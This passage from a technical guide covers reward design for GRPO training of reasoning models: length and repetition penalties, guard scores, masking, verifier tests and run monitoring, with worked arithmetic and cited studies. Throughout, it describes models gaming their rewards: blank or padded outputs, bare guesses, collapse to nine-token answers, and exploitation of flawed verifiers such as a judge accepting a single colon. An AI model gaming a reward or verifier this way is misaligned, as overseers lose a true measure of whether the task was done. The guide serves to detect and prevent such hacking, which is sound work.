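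Adly and colleagues don't identify a cause. The model may have been exploiting the reward, since asterisks make an output longer without repeating any sequence of words, which would raise the cosine reward for wrong answers. But several rewards fell during the episode, including the repetition term, so if the model was exploiting the reward, it was not doing it well. Ordinary instability is at least as plausible. Adly and colleagues credit the recovery to the balance of reward terms, but that can't be checked without a run that leaves out one of the terms. The final model scored 0.2 to 2.3 points higher than its fine-tuned starting point on three of four medical tests and 0.4 points lower on the fourth.

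### Multiplying instead of adding

An earlier section described a model that learned to put a bare guess in the box when brevity earned as much as correctness. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, explain why a smaller weight may not prevent this. Let *R* be the task reward, *S* a score that rises as outputs get shorter, and λ its weight. With the sum *R* + λ*S*, the advantage in GRPO is

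((*R* − mean of *R*) + λ(*S* − mean of *S*)) / standard deviation of the sum

If every answer in the group is wrong, *R* is constant and λ cancels, just as the size of the format bonus did, so the shortest wrong answer gets the largest advantage however small λ is. In their experiments, an additive term shortened answers quickly and damaged task performance at every weight they tried.

Their alternative, GR³, multiplies the task reward by a factor that falls with length:

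reward = *R* / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

If α is 1, a correct answer of average length receives a reward of 0.5, and one of twice the average length receives 0.33. A wrong answer receives 0 at any length, so an all-wrong group contributes nothing. Because length is measured against the group's own average, a correct answer of a given length is penalized less on a hard problem that needs long solutions than on an easy one.

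*R* must not include a format bonus that wrong answers can earn, because a fully formatted blank answer would then outscore a longer, fully formatted wrong attempt. The designer should apply the length multiplier only to the correctness reward and add any format term afterwards.

Li, Lou and colleagues compared several methods after 800 training steps. Truncation gives a reward of 0 to any output over a fixed length. The method they call Efficiently subtracts a length penalty from the reward for correct answers only, and the number after its name is the penalty's weight.

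| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length term | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 4,000 | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Truncation at 8,000 | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Efficiently, 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Efficiently, 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

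GR³ has the highest accuracy, though it still uses far more tokens on AIME than truncation does. Restricting a length penalty to right answers isn't always enough, since accuracy collapsed on the easier test in the two Efficiently rows. Li, Lou and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards shallow reasoning on easy problems. They also tried a penalty modelled on the one for Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model. This penalty applies to wrong answers as well, and the run collapsed.

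Truncation looks much better in another study. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that poor optimisation causes most of the accuracy loss blamed on length penalties. They gave 0 to any output over 4,000 tokens and changed the rest of the training:

- They normalised advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group.
- They loosened the upper clipping limit, which had been blocking updates to rare words such as "wait" and "alternatively".
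- They replaced groups in which all 16 outputs earned the same reward. At the start nearly half the groups earned only zeros, mainly because every output was too long.

DeepSeek-R1-7B's average output length on five mathematics tests fell by 69 per cent, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose slightly on all five. Wrong answers shrank most. On AIME, they fell from 736 reasoning steps to 131, while right answers fell from 245 to 108. More elaborate length penalties gave a different balance between accuracy and length but no overall improvement.

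The two studies disagree less than they seem to. *DLER* also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which went from 29.8 to 34.4 per cent on AIME with outputs of 3,551 tokens. Judging by the scores in the table above, Li, Lou and colleagues appear to have used a model of the same size, and their truncated version reached 32.5 per cent with 3,419 tokens. But *DLER* compares its result with the model before training, while Li, Lou and colleagues compare theirs with a model that trained without a length limit and improved much more. Truncation can preserve the accuracy a model already has and still give up some of the improvement that longer outputs would have brought.

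### Choosing a limit, and what it can cost

The simplest of these designs caps length and gives no reward for being under the cap, so a short wrong answer has no advantage over a longer wrong answer within the cap. Choosing the cap is difficult. Yeo and colleagues found that a limit of about 8,000 tokens gave better results than either 4,000 or 16,000 with the same number of training samples. They suggest that a model needs more training to learn to use a longer limit. A cap shorter than most of the model's current right answers will also turn many groups into all-zero groups, as it did in *DLER*.

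Accuracy losses tend to appear on the hardest problems, so an average can hide them. Liu, Dong and colleagues applied most of their method to a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, with a cap of 6,000 tokens. The model's accuracy held or improved on three tests but fell from 66.4 to 63.5 per cent on AIME. They recovered the loss by blending some of the changes into the original model, which made outputs somewhat longer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a penalty on total length shortened outputs by more than 56 per cent but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9 points, apparently by removing steps the solutions needed. A fixed penalty for every step severely reduced accuracy on AIME. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) lists a mismatch between the penalty and the problem's difficulty as one reason length terms reduce accuracy.

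Total length also may not show which section of a response is growing. When Zeng and colleagues trained on general-domain data without their length term, which compares the lengths of the thinking and answer sections, the thinking section stayed about the same length while the answer section grew rapidly. With the term, both sections grew together and the answer section was shorter. Designers should therefore record the length of each section separately for correct and incorrect responses. Growth only in incorrect responses or only in the answer section is a likely sign of padding.

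## Writing guards for empty and repetitive outputs

A length cap doesn't catch blank outputs or repetitive outputs that end before the cap. Removing reward from both requires a guard, and its designer has to decide what to detect, where to set the threshold, and what score to give.

### Measuring repetition

The simplest measure is the distinct n-gram ratio. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and

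ratio = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

Suppose an output consists of "the answer is 42" written ten times. Its 40 words contain 38 three-word sequences, but only four different ones: "the answer is", "answer is 42", "is 42 the" and "42 the answer". The ratio of different sequences to total sequences is 4/38, or about 0.105. A text that never repeats a three-word sequence has a ratio of 1.

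The longest repeated substring is the longest run of characters that occurs at least twice. In the same output, it covers 152 of the 169 characters if the two occurrences may overlap, and 84 if they may not. This measure detects long copied passages, such as a solution the model writes out twice, without counting short stock phrases. It is worse at detecting near-copies because one changed word breaks the match.

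Compressibility is the size of the text after compression divided by its original size. A general-purpose compressor such as zlib replaces a repeated passage with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so the ten copies shrink from 169 bytes to fewer than 30. The designer doesn't have to choose *n*, but the compressor's fixed overhead makes very short texts look less repetitive than they are.

None of the three detects the other kinds of degenerate output. An empty output has no n-grams, so its ratio is 0 divided by 0 and the result depends on how the programmer handled that case. The nonsensical pencil answer about green dividing the teacher repeats nothing, so it gets a perfect ratio of 1.

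Blanks therefore need their own test, in addition to the earlier test of the answer slot. It can strip the tags and whitespace and check that some text remains. Any minimum length should be very low. The pencil problem takes one line of working, so a minimum of 100 words would teach the model to pad.

### Why one threshold doesn't fit every output

The ratio of distinct to total n-grams falls as a text gets longer, even when the text is sound. Later sentences tend to repeat phrases such as "we need to" and "is equal to", which add to the total but not to the distinct count. In a simple invented model, half of a text's three-word sequences are new and the other half are drawn at random from 200 common ones. The expected ratio is 0.94 for a text with 100 sequences, 0.68 for one with 1,000 and 0.52 for one with 10,000. A threshold of 0.6 would pass the first two texts and fail the third, although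 all three are equally good.

Lists can lower the ratio of distinct three-word sequences at any length. A model might solve part of the pencil problem by writing "Box 1 has 12 pencils, Box 2 has 12 pencils" and so on to Box 7. Of this list's 33 three-word sequences, 22 are distinct, so its ratio is 0.67. In a long list whose rows have *w* words and differ in only one of them, the ratio approaches 3/*w*, which is 0.25 for rows of 12 words. Tables also repeat units and separators, code repeats variable names and loop headers, and proofs that check many cases one by one are similarly repetitive.

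A loop can also look like a list. If the model repeatedly writes "the answer is 42" with a running number after each copy, each row has five words and the ratio approaches 0.6, the same limit as for the list of boxes. Replacing all numbers with a placeholder before counting would expose this loop, but it would also make the legitimate list look like a loop. Markup can hide repetition too, which is one possible explanation for the asterisks in Adly and colleagues' medical model.

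The opposite error occurs when a loop barely lowers the ratio because the rest of the output is long and varied. If 2,000 words without repetition precede a 300-word loop, the ratio for the whole output is still about 0.87. Measuring the ratio in windows of, say, 200 words and taking the lowest value solves this and also keeps the measured length constant.

Another approach is to count only repetition that is unlikely in sound text. *ReasonXL* (2026), on training models to reason in languages other than English, penalises three patterns:

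- sequences of one to five tokens that repeat back to back
- any token that makes up more than 15 per cent of the text
- four or more identical characters in a row

The list of boxes passes the first test because no five-token sequence in it repeats back to back. But some loops also get through the limits. For example, the phrase "7 times 12 is 84, so" has seven tokens if each word, number and comma counts as one. In a long loop of this phrase, no sequence of five tokens or fewer repeats back to back, and each token makes up about 14 per cent of the text, just under the limit.

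### Calibrating on correct outputs

A designer can set the threshold by finding out how much correct outputs repeat themselves. The procedure needs only the starting model and the verifier:

1. Sample outputs for the training problems with the same settings as the planned run.
2. Keep the correct ones and sort them by length and type of task.
3. Calculate the repetition measure for each, and set a threshold that almost none of them crosses.
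4. Read the outputs nearest the threshold, then run the guard on a collection of known loops to see how many it catches.

The guard has to flag almost no correct outputs, because one false alarm can reverse the training signal for a whole group. A lone right answer worth 1 among seven wrong answers worth 0 has an advantage of +2.65. If the guard wrongly flags it as a loop and gives it −0.5, its advantage becomes −2.65 and every wrong answer gains probability. If the guard flags none of 3,000 correct outputs, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, since the 95 per cent upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size.

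At a cold start, the few correct outputs in the sample come mostly from easy problems and tend to be short, so a threshold that suits them may be too strict once the model writes longer solutions. The designer can add worked solutions to harder problems to the sample, and should repeat the measurement as outputs lengthen.

A more forgiving option exempts correct answers from the repetition test, since the verifier has already accepted them. The model could then reach the right answer and keep repeating itself without penalty. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a small model for text and images, instead multiplies the answer reward by 0.1 when the code detects repetition, so a correct but repetitive response keeps a tenth of its answer reward. It uses the same multiplier for format violations such as too many answer boxes or overly brief reasoning steps.

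If wrong answers earn 0, the multiplier leaves them at 0, so rewards in an all-wrong group stay equal, but it also can't deter loops in wrong answers. A multiplier is unsafe if wrong answers earn negative rewards, because adding a loop would raise the reward, for example from −1 to −0.1.

### Why a score of zero may not deter

The effect of scoring a degenerate output 0 depends on the score that a genuine but wrong attempt receives. Under a correctness-gated bonus with no other terms, that attempt also receives 0. A guard that assigns 0 then only removes bonuses, so GRPO treats a blank output the same as a careful solution with one mistake.

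If wrong attempts can earn less than 0, a guard that gives blank outputs 0 rewards them more than those attempts. Suppose a length penalty subtracts 0.3 from each of six wrong attempts, while two blank outputs avoid the penalty and earn 0. The mean reward is −0.225 and the standard deviation is about 0.13.

| Guard score for a blank | Advantage of the six wrong attempts | Advantage of the two blanks |
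|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| −1 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

With a guard score of 0, training on this group pushes the model toward empty outputs. A guard score of −1 reverses the signs of the advantages and leaves their sizes unchanged. Any guard score below −0.3 would give the second row, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between scores.

The guard score for an empty or repetitive output has to be lower than the lowest total reward a genuine attempt can receive. To find that total, a designer adds up every penalty that could apply at once. For example, when *DAPO*'s soft overlong punishment is added to a 0-or-1 reward, a genuine but wrong answer can fall to −1, so a guard score of −1 would tie with it.

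Going far below that floor has a drawback in groups that contain a right answer. The next table shows a group with one right answer worth 1, six wrong but non-degenerate answers worth 0, and one degenerate output.

| Guard score | Right answer | Wrong answers | Degenerate output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| −0.5 | +2.40 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| −1 | +2.00 | 0 | −2.00 |
| −10 | +0.63 | +0.33 | −2.63 |

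Scoring the degenerate output at −10 increases the spread of scores so much that the right answer gets less than a quarter of its original advantage, and the wrong answers gain probability. A score of −0.5 also discourages the degenerate output but preserves most of the signal for correctness.

Even a well-chosen score for the outputs a guard catches only teaches the model to avoid those outputs. When every answer in a group is wrong, the guard equally reinforces all the outputs it doesn't catch, including a guess of 50 with no reasoning.

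### Graded penalties also charge honest outputs

Many implementations have no threshold and subtract more reward as repetition increases. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, a page of documentation for the company's TRL training library, describes a function that returns

−1 × (1 − number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams)

By default, the repetition penalty uses three-token sequences. If each word is one token, ten copies of "the answer is 42" score about −0.89. An output with fewer than three tokens, including an empty one, scores 0, the highest possible score. An output with all the tags but nothing between them also scores close to 0, because the tags contain few repeated sequences.

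When every answer is wrong, this function can favor an empty output over serious attempts. Suppose seven serious attempts each have a ratio of 0.9 and lose 0.1, while an eighth output is empty and loses nothing. If no other reward term separates them, the empty output gets an advantage of +2.65 and each attempt gets −0.38. The nonsensical pencil answer would get the same advantage in place of the empty output, since it repeats nothing. The function discourages loops, but it needs a separate guard against blank and nonsensical outputs.

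*OmniVL-Guard* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to train a model that detects forged text, images and video and locates the altered parts. The paper adds it to the task score and to a format reward of 0.2 for complete think and answer tags. An output whose ratio falls below 0.8 therefore loses more for repetition than it gains from the format reward.

The penalty can also outweigh the reward for a mediocre answer. When the task is to locate alterations, Shen and colleagues score the overlap *m* between the model's answer and the true location as (e^(3*m*) − 1) / (e³ − 1). An overlap of one half earns 0.18, less than the 0.2 deducted for a ratio of 0.8. Their ablations test how they scale and balance the task rewards, so the gains there don't show what the repetition term contributes.

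Because the ratio falls with length, a graded penalty is partly a hidden length penalty. In the invented model above, the penalty is 0.06 for a text with 100 sequences, 0.32 for one with 1,000 and 0.48 for one with 10,000. *HAPO* (2025), which presents a method for training models to reason concisely, reports a test consistent with this. Adding a penalty for repeated three-word sequences shortened the outputs further, but accuracy fell by about a further 5 per cent on GSM8K, 8 per cent on MATH-500 and 9 per cent on AIME 2024.

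*HAPO* suggests that the penalty was too strong and that longer sequences or a smaller weight might help. The penalty's formula supports that suspicion, because it gives the share of tokens inside repeated sequences the same weight as a correct answer. If every occurrence counts, 27 of the 35 words in the list of boxes lie inside a repeated sequence, so a correct solution consisting of that list would lose 0.77, compared with 0.33 under Hugging Face's formula.

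A repetition penalty can give right answers negative advantages, even when they still earn more than wrong ones. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with a length penalty, but the arithmetic is the same for repetition. Three of six outputs are right, and the penalty cuts their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong ones earn 0. The third right answer's reward is now below the group's mean, so its advantage drops from 1 to −0.17. The penalty on right answers therefore has to be small compared with the reward for correctness, not just small enough to keep every right answer above every wrong one.

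*ReasonXL* limits these drawbacks by dividing the raw penalty by the square root of the number of tokens, capping the result at 1, and giving it a weight of 0.3, compared with 1.0 for accuracy, 0.2 for using the right language and 0.1 for format. At full strength the penalty cancels the language and format bonuses, so a loop in fluent, well-formatted German with a wrong answer gets a total reward of 0. Because of the square root, a few stray repetitions matter less in a long text, but an endless loop still increases the penalty until it reaches the cap.

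The main argument for a graded penalty is that it avoids a sudden jump at a threshold. *ARCHER* (2026), a paper on reasoning in small models, prefers a soft penalty to a hard failure condition for this reason and considers it better suited to such models. Its penalty is λ × (*T* − *T*_max) / *T*_max for an output of *T* tokens, and 0 below *T*_max. Its stated purpose includes discouraging repetition, but it depends only on length, so a repetitive output that ends before *T*_max receives no penalty.

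A jump in the penalty at the threshold matters less if the threshold is calibrated to be far from honest outputs. A designer can also combine the two approaches by applying no penalty above the threshold and one that increases gradually below it. GRPO can still amplify small differences in penalty between loops, but honest outputs above the threshold receive no penalty.

### Leaving outputs out of the update

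The third option is masking, in which the training code excludes an output from the update, neither rewarding nor penalising it. Masking makes sense when the score is a poor measure of the output's quality. For example, the model should not learn from a verifier crash or a test server timeout. Truncated outputs are harder to classify, because each may be an unfinished but sound solution or a repetitive loop.

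Masking a degenerate output treats it better than a wrong answer. In the group with one right answer, six wrong ones and one degenerate output, masking the degenerate output before calculating the mean gives the right answer an advantage of +2.45, each wrong answer −0.41 and the masked output 0. If the model tends to run past the length limit on problems it would otherwise get wrong, masking lets it avoid the negative advantage that a finished wrong answer would receive. Giving truncated outputs a reward of 0, as Liu and colleagues did in *DLER*, removes this protection but also penalises sound reasoning that needed more tokens.

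*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) masked outputs that contained no readable answer. It trained Qwen3.5-4B to judge whether a transcript showed reward hacking and give a boxed probability from 0 to 100. The reward was 1 minus the squared error of that probability. On a held-out dataset, the results changed as follows.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a readable probability | 61% | 67.5% |
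| Outputs that reached the length limit | 42% | 34.1% |

The model got somewhat better at finishing even though it never lost reward for failing to finish. This can happen because every output that gained probability had a readable answer. But the improvement was small, and almost a third of outputs still gave no usable answer. Giving unreadable outputs a reward of 0 would have discouraged them much more strongly, since readable outputs averaged about 0.7 to 0.8 during training. Quan and colleagues did not test this alternative, and they present the run as a single case study.

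### Overlapping rules in Phi-4-reasoning

Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that combines hard overrides with a graded repetition term. The company used GRPO to train Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The total reward is

(8 × accuracy score + repetition score) ÷ 13

A right answer has an accuracy score of 1, which falls towards 0.5 as the output grows from 25,600 tokens to the limit of 31,744. A wrong answer scores −1 when it is very short and −0.5 from 3,702 tokens upwards. Regardless of its accuracy score, an output without its end marker, as happens after truncation, gets −0.5, and one with missing or incorrect think tags gets −1.

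The repetition score does not penalize ordinary phrases because it counts only five-word sequences that occur more than five times. The score is the negative of the larger of two quantities: the share of five-word sequences that repeat this often, and the count of the most frequent one divided by a fifth of the number of words. The list of seven boxes receives no penalty because its rows have five words and differ in their numbers.

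These are the totals for several kinds of output, assuming that the loop fills nearly the whole text.

| Output | Accuracy score | Repetition score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, up to 25,600 tokens | +1.00 | 0 | +0.62 |
| Wrong answer, 3,702 tokens or more | −0.50 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Truncated working without repetition | −0.50 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Truncated loop of a ten-word sentence | −0.50 | −1 | −0.38 |
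| Wrong answer, 1,000 tokens | −0.92 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Blank with its think tags | −1.00 | 0 | −0.62 |

Blank outputs correctly get the lowest score. But the override gives incomplete outputs the best score a wrong answer can get, so a repetitive output that is truncated scores higher than a complete, honest attempt of 1,000 tokens that gets the answer wrong. The repetition score has too little weight to prevent this.

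The description doesn't specify which override takes precedence, and this also affects the total. A loop inside the thinking section usually ends without an end marker or a closing think tag when the program cuts it off, so both overrides could apply. If the code applies the −0.5, the total is the one in the table. If it applies the −1, the total is −0.69, lower than any other row. When an output breaks several rules, a guard should give it the lowest of their scores.

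Microsoft reports that wrong answers lengthened faster than right ones, which it attributes to the reward's design, and that the reward levelled off as more outputs hit the length limit. It doesn't report loops. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 74.6 to 81.3 per cent over 90 steps, so the weaknesses in the scoring did no obvious harm. But the model could already solve most such problems before the run. In a group where every answer is wrong, one truncated loop among seven short attempts could still receive the largest advantage.

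A guard for the running example can avoid these conflicts by checking in a fixed order. With a correctness-gated bonus and no length term, honest failures earn 0, and the rules might be:

1. If nothing remains after removing the tags and whitespace, give −0.5.
2. If the output is wrong or truncated, and its most repetitive window falls below the calibrated threshold, give −0.5.
3. If the output is truncated but doesn't loop, give 0.
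4. Otherwise, apply the normal reward.

The second rule exempts finished right answers, and the third treats unfinished work as an ordinary failure.

### A small repetition term beside a larger length term

*Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, compared three rewards for training Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. Each reward was a weighted sum, but an output without the required tags received a total reward of 0. Pradipta trained five models with each reward, more than most comparisons in this area.

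| Reward term or result | Simple | With length and repetition | With reasoning markers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Weight on format | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight on length | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on non-repetition | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight on phrases such as "Step 1" | – | – | 0.1 |
| Test accuracy | 48.4% | 22.8% | 29.9% |
| Mean output length in tokens | 287 | 412 | 385 |

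Three of the five runs with the second reward collapsed. Pradipta found that the models had learned to write long, empty responses to collect the length reward, and concluded that simple rewards work better.

No run added a repetition term alone, so the results don't show that such terms are harmful. The formulas point instead to the length term, which rises with length up to 500 tokens for both right and wrong answers. After weighting, lengthening a wrong answer from almost nothing to 500 tokens adds 0.08 to its reward, while the repetition term subtracts at most 0.05. Even with the full repetition penalty, a model could therefore gain 0.03 by replacing a very short wrong answer with a 500-token loop, and GRPO would magnify that difference whenever a group had no right answer.

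### Gibberish after a decoding penalty

"Repetition penalty" also refers to a setting that changes how a model picks its next token and is unrelated to the reward. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the program divides the raw score of every token that has already appeared by a factor greater than 1 before each choice.

Suppose the correct next token has a raw score of 20 and has appeared before, while a wrong one has a score of 19.5 and hasn't. Without a penalty, the correct token is about 1.6 times as likely as the wrong one. Dividing its score by a repetition penalty of 1.05 lowers it to 19.05, which makes the correct token 0.64 times as likely as the wrong one. This matters a great deal in code and arithmetic, where correct text has to reuse the same names, digits and brackets.

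*Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025), an experimenter's log, describes a run that used this setting. The experimenter was training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write programs that solve ARC puzzles, which involve transforming coloured grids. After about 5,000 steps, the model began repeating the same text until it reached the 1,024-token limit. The experimenter then added a repetition penalty of 1.05, later 1.02, and the model produced gibberish.

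The log's to-do list makes it fairly clear that this was the decoding setting. The list has a frequency penalty, which is also a decoding setting, as a possible replacement, and a reward penalty for repeated n-grams as something still to add. So the log isn't evidence against penalising repetition in the reward.

The evidence that the decoding setting caused the gibberish is also weak. The experimenter observed that the model seemed to get one token wrong and then lose track of what it was doing, which the setting could cause. But the run had already begun to collapse before the change, and the later experiments kept the factor at 1.02, so they don't show what would have happened without it.

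Masking truncated outputs didn't prevent collapse either. Runs that started afresh with a factor of 1.05 collapsed with or without it. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model seemed to delay the truncated outputs, but they still appeared eventually.

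## Testing the reward before and during training

A designer can run a reward function on hand-written outputs before training starts. The function below combines the choices from the previous sections. If its last argument, `pay_wrong_attempts`, is true, a wrong answer in the full layout earns a bonus of 0.1, which can help at a cold start. If it is false, only right answers earn the bonus.

```
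reward(output, reference, truncated, pay_wrong_attempts):

    # Guard against blanks
    text = output minus tags, placeholder words and outer spaces
    if text is empty: return -0.5

    # Attempt test
    slots = contents of every closed pair of answer tags after the
            closing think tag (anywhere, if there is no think tag)
    attempted = there is exactly one slot
                and it holds one finished number

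    # Correctness
    if attempted:           answer = the number in the slot
    else if slots is empty: answer = the last number in the text
    else:                   answer = nothing
    correct = not truncated and answer equals reference

    # Guard against loops
    looping = the most repetitive window is below the threshold
    if looping and not correct: return -0.5

    # Format bonus
    bonus = 0
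    if the layout is complete and attempted
       and not looping and not truncated
       and (correct or pay_wrong_attempts): bonus = 0.1

    return (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + bonus
```

The placeholder words are the text between the answer tags in the prompt's sample layout, such as "your answer here". If an output has no answer tags, the function reads the last number in the output, so a correct answer outside the layout still earns a reward of 1. The function never chooses among several answer slots.

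### Scoring hand-made outputs

Here are twelve outputs for the pencil problem, whose answer is 65.

| Output | Bonus for right answers only | Bonus for any attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Right working, 65, full layout | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Right working that ends in 65, no tags | 1 | 1 |
| Long loop, then 65, full layout | 1 | 1 |
| Careful working with one slip, 75, full layout | 0 | 0.1 |
| Guess of 50 with no working, full layout | 0 | 0.1 |
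| Working, then five answer slots holding 61 to 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound working, truncated before the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Empty output | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both pairs of tags with nothing inside | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Placeholder words copied from the prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Long loop, then 84, full layout | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Loop that runs into the length limit | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The scores have to satisfy three rules:

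1. A right answer in the full layout, with no loop, earns more than any other right answer.
2. Any finished right answer earns more than any wrong or unfinished output.
3. An honest failure, even one that loses a tag or runs out of room, earns more than a blank, a copied template or a loop without a right answer.

Both columns pass. The order of the rewards matters more than the distances between them, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group. These checks belong in the code's automated tests, so they run again whenever someone edits the reward.

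Passing the test doesn't make the reward function perfect. The guess of 50 gets the same score as the careful attempt in both columns. The nonsensical output about green dividing the teacher scores 0, and so does an honest mistake under the stricter bonus.

The verifier needs its own test cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit of four configurations of common mathematics verifiers. The configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. One verifier also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. The test set should therefore include several ways of writing a correct answer such as 65, near misses such as 64 and 66, and near misses for very large answers.

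### A right answer inside a loop

The third row of the table is hard to score because the verifier accepted the answer, but a model shouldn't write this way. The table below compares four possible scores for the looping output, giving its advantage in three situations. Each situation uses a group of eight outputs in which other right answers earn 1.1 and wrong ones earn 0.

| Score for the looping right answer | Seven wrong answers | One clean right answer, six wrong | Seven clean right answers |
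|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, as normal | +2.65 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 1, without the bonus | +2.65 | +1.62 | −2.65 |
| 0.11, a tenth of normal | +2.65 | −0.11 | −2.65 |
| −0.5, as for other loops | −2.65 | −1.37 | −2.65 |

Withholding only the bonus has sensible effects. When right answers are scarce, the model keeps nearly all the credit for a right answer. When the whole group gets the problem right, the looping output scores lowest and GRPO penalizes it at full strength. The −0.5 score is most harmful in the first column, where it reverses the training signal as a false alarm would.

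The drawback is that a false alarm receives the same penalty as a real loop in the last column. Training could make a correct solution less likely just because it lists seven boxes one by one. The designer should therefore track how often the guard flags correct answers.

### The constant-output test

A model can exploit a reward most simply by writing the same thing every time. To test for this, a designer writes a set of fixed strings, scores each one on every training problem, and compares its average reward with that of outputs sampled from the starting model. No fixed string should earn more than an honest attempt. The set should include:

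- an empty string and a pair of blank tags
- the prompt's template
- "I don't know"
- each option of a multiple-choice question
- the dataset's most common answers, in the full layout

Simple tricks that depend on the problem deserve the same test, such as copying the question or answering with its last number.

The average reward can be misleading, though. Suppose an honest attempt is right 10 per cent of the time and keeps the full layout half the time, while a fixed answer of 50 is right 1 per cent of the time and always keeps the layout. If wrong attempts can earn the bonus, the honest attempt averages 0.15 and the fixed answer 0.11, so the reward seems safe. But in a group with seven honest attempts and one fixed answer, the fixed answer has an average advantage of about +0.29. Nearly half of these groups contain no right attempt, so only the bonus makes their rewards differ, and it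 sets the scale of the advantages. If only right answers can earn the bonus, the fixed answer's average advantage is about −0.21. The test should therefore also put each string into sampled groups and compute its average advantage.

Testing with blank and meaningless strings matters even more when the verifier is a language model. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted a single colon as a response. In another study they cover, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed on competition mathematics within about 170 steps, mostly to empty outputs.

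A designer can't anticipate every string that would fool the verifier, so it helps to sample a few thousand outputs and read the wrong ones with the highest rewards. These show which tricks the model already produces. Experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, suggest why that matters. When they planted flaws in a verifier for arithmetic tasks, the harm grew with the reward advantage of the trigger multiplied by how often the model used it at the start. A verifier that accepted any output containing "python" cut accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent, while a flaw that gave the reward only half the time did no such harm because the model never exploited it.

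### What to record during the run

Tests on the starting model go out of date because the model changes. A run should log at least these six things:

- each reward term separately, before weighting
- accuracy on held-out problems, measured with a different extractor from the one in the reward
- the share of groups in which every output has the same reward
- output length, separately for right and wrong answers
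- the rate of empty outputs
- how often the guard fires on right answers

A format bonus can lower the share of groups with identical rewards by creating differences between wrong answers. This share normally measures how much computation is wasted, so the drop can be mistaken for progress. It is safer to compute the share from correctness alone, then count the groups whose answers are all wrong but whose rewards differ. The bonus can also undermine the group filter in *DAPO*. If the code drops only groups with identical total rewards, an all-wrong group passes the filter whenever only some of its outputs earn the bonus.

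Total reward can look normal even after the outputs have changed completely. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to choose the better of two research ideas, rewarding it for the right choice and the right format. Late in the run, near step 24,000, outputs grew very long and the reward fell sharply. Output length then dropped to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to about its earlier level. A chart of the reward alone would not have shown this change in length. The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking, since the model had stopped reasoning and wrote only what the reward required. But the recovery suggests that the reasoning had not been helping much on this task.

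The held-out check has to continue throughout the run. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment with a rule-based checker for logic problems, the training reward and the true reward began to diverge only around step 250. They recommend logging a trusted reward alongside the training reward, and measuring the verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of the run.

If the reward is stuck at zero, Verma's book recommends checking the variance within groups, the extractor and the format reward. If the reward rises while test scores fall, it recommends checking the reward terms and the model's behaviour. The table below extends this approach of working from symptom to cause to the problems in the previous sections.

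| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness stays at zero while the format term rises | The extractor misses right answers, or the problems are too hard | Read outputs by hand; loosen the extractor, or use easier problems or worked examples |
| The format term reaches its maximum and held-out accuracy falls | Wrong answers earn the bonus | Make the bonus depend on a right answer |
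| Training reward rises, but a second extractor finds no gain | The model has learned the layout or a flaw in the verifier | Read a sample of accepted outputs and repair the verifier |
| A second extractor finds many more right answers than the reward credits | Extraction is too strict | Credit right answers outside the layout, but withhold the bonus |
| Many groups have different rewards but no right answers | Format, length or repetition terms set the scale | Restrict those terms to right answers, and filter groups by correctness |
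| Outputs shrink to a few tokens | Guessing pays as well as working, or a term rewards brevity | Remove the brevity term; use problems that are hard to guess |
| Only wrong answers get longer | The loss averages over each output's tokens, or a term rewards length | Use a constant divisor; stop rewarding length in wrong answers |
| More outputs reach the length limit | Loops, a length reward, or a limit that is too short | Measure repetition before raising the limit |
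| Empty outputs become more common | The guard's score isn't below that of an honest failure, or a judge accepts blanks | Lower the score; reject blanks before the verifier runs |
| The guard flags more right answers as they lengthen | The threshold came from shorter solutions | Recalibrate it on recent right answers |

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the table only narrows the search. Reading a few dozen outputs is usually the quickest way to tell the causes apart.

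### When better layout looks like better reasoning

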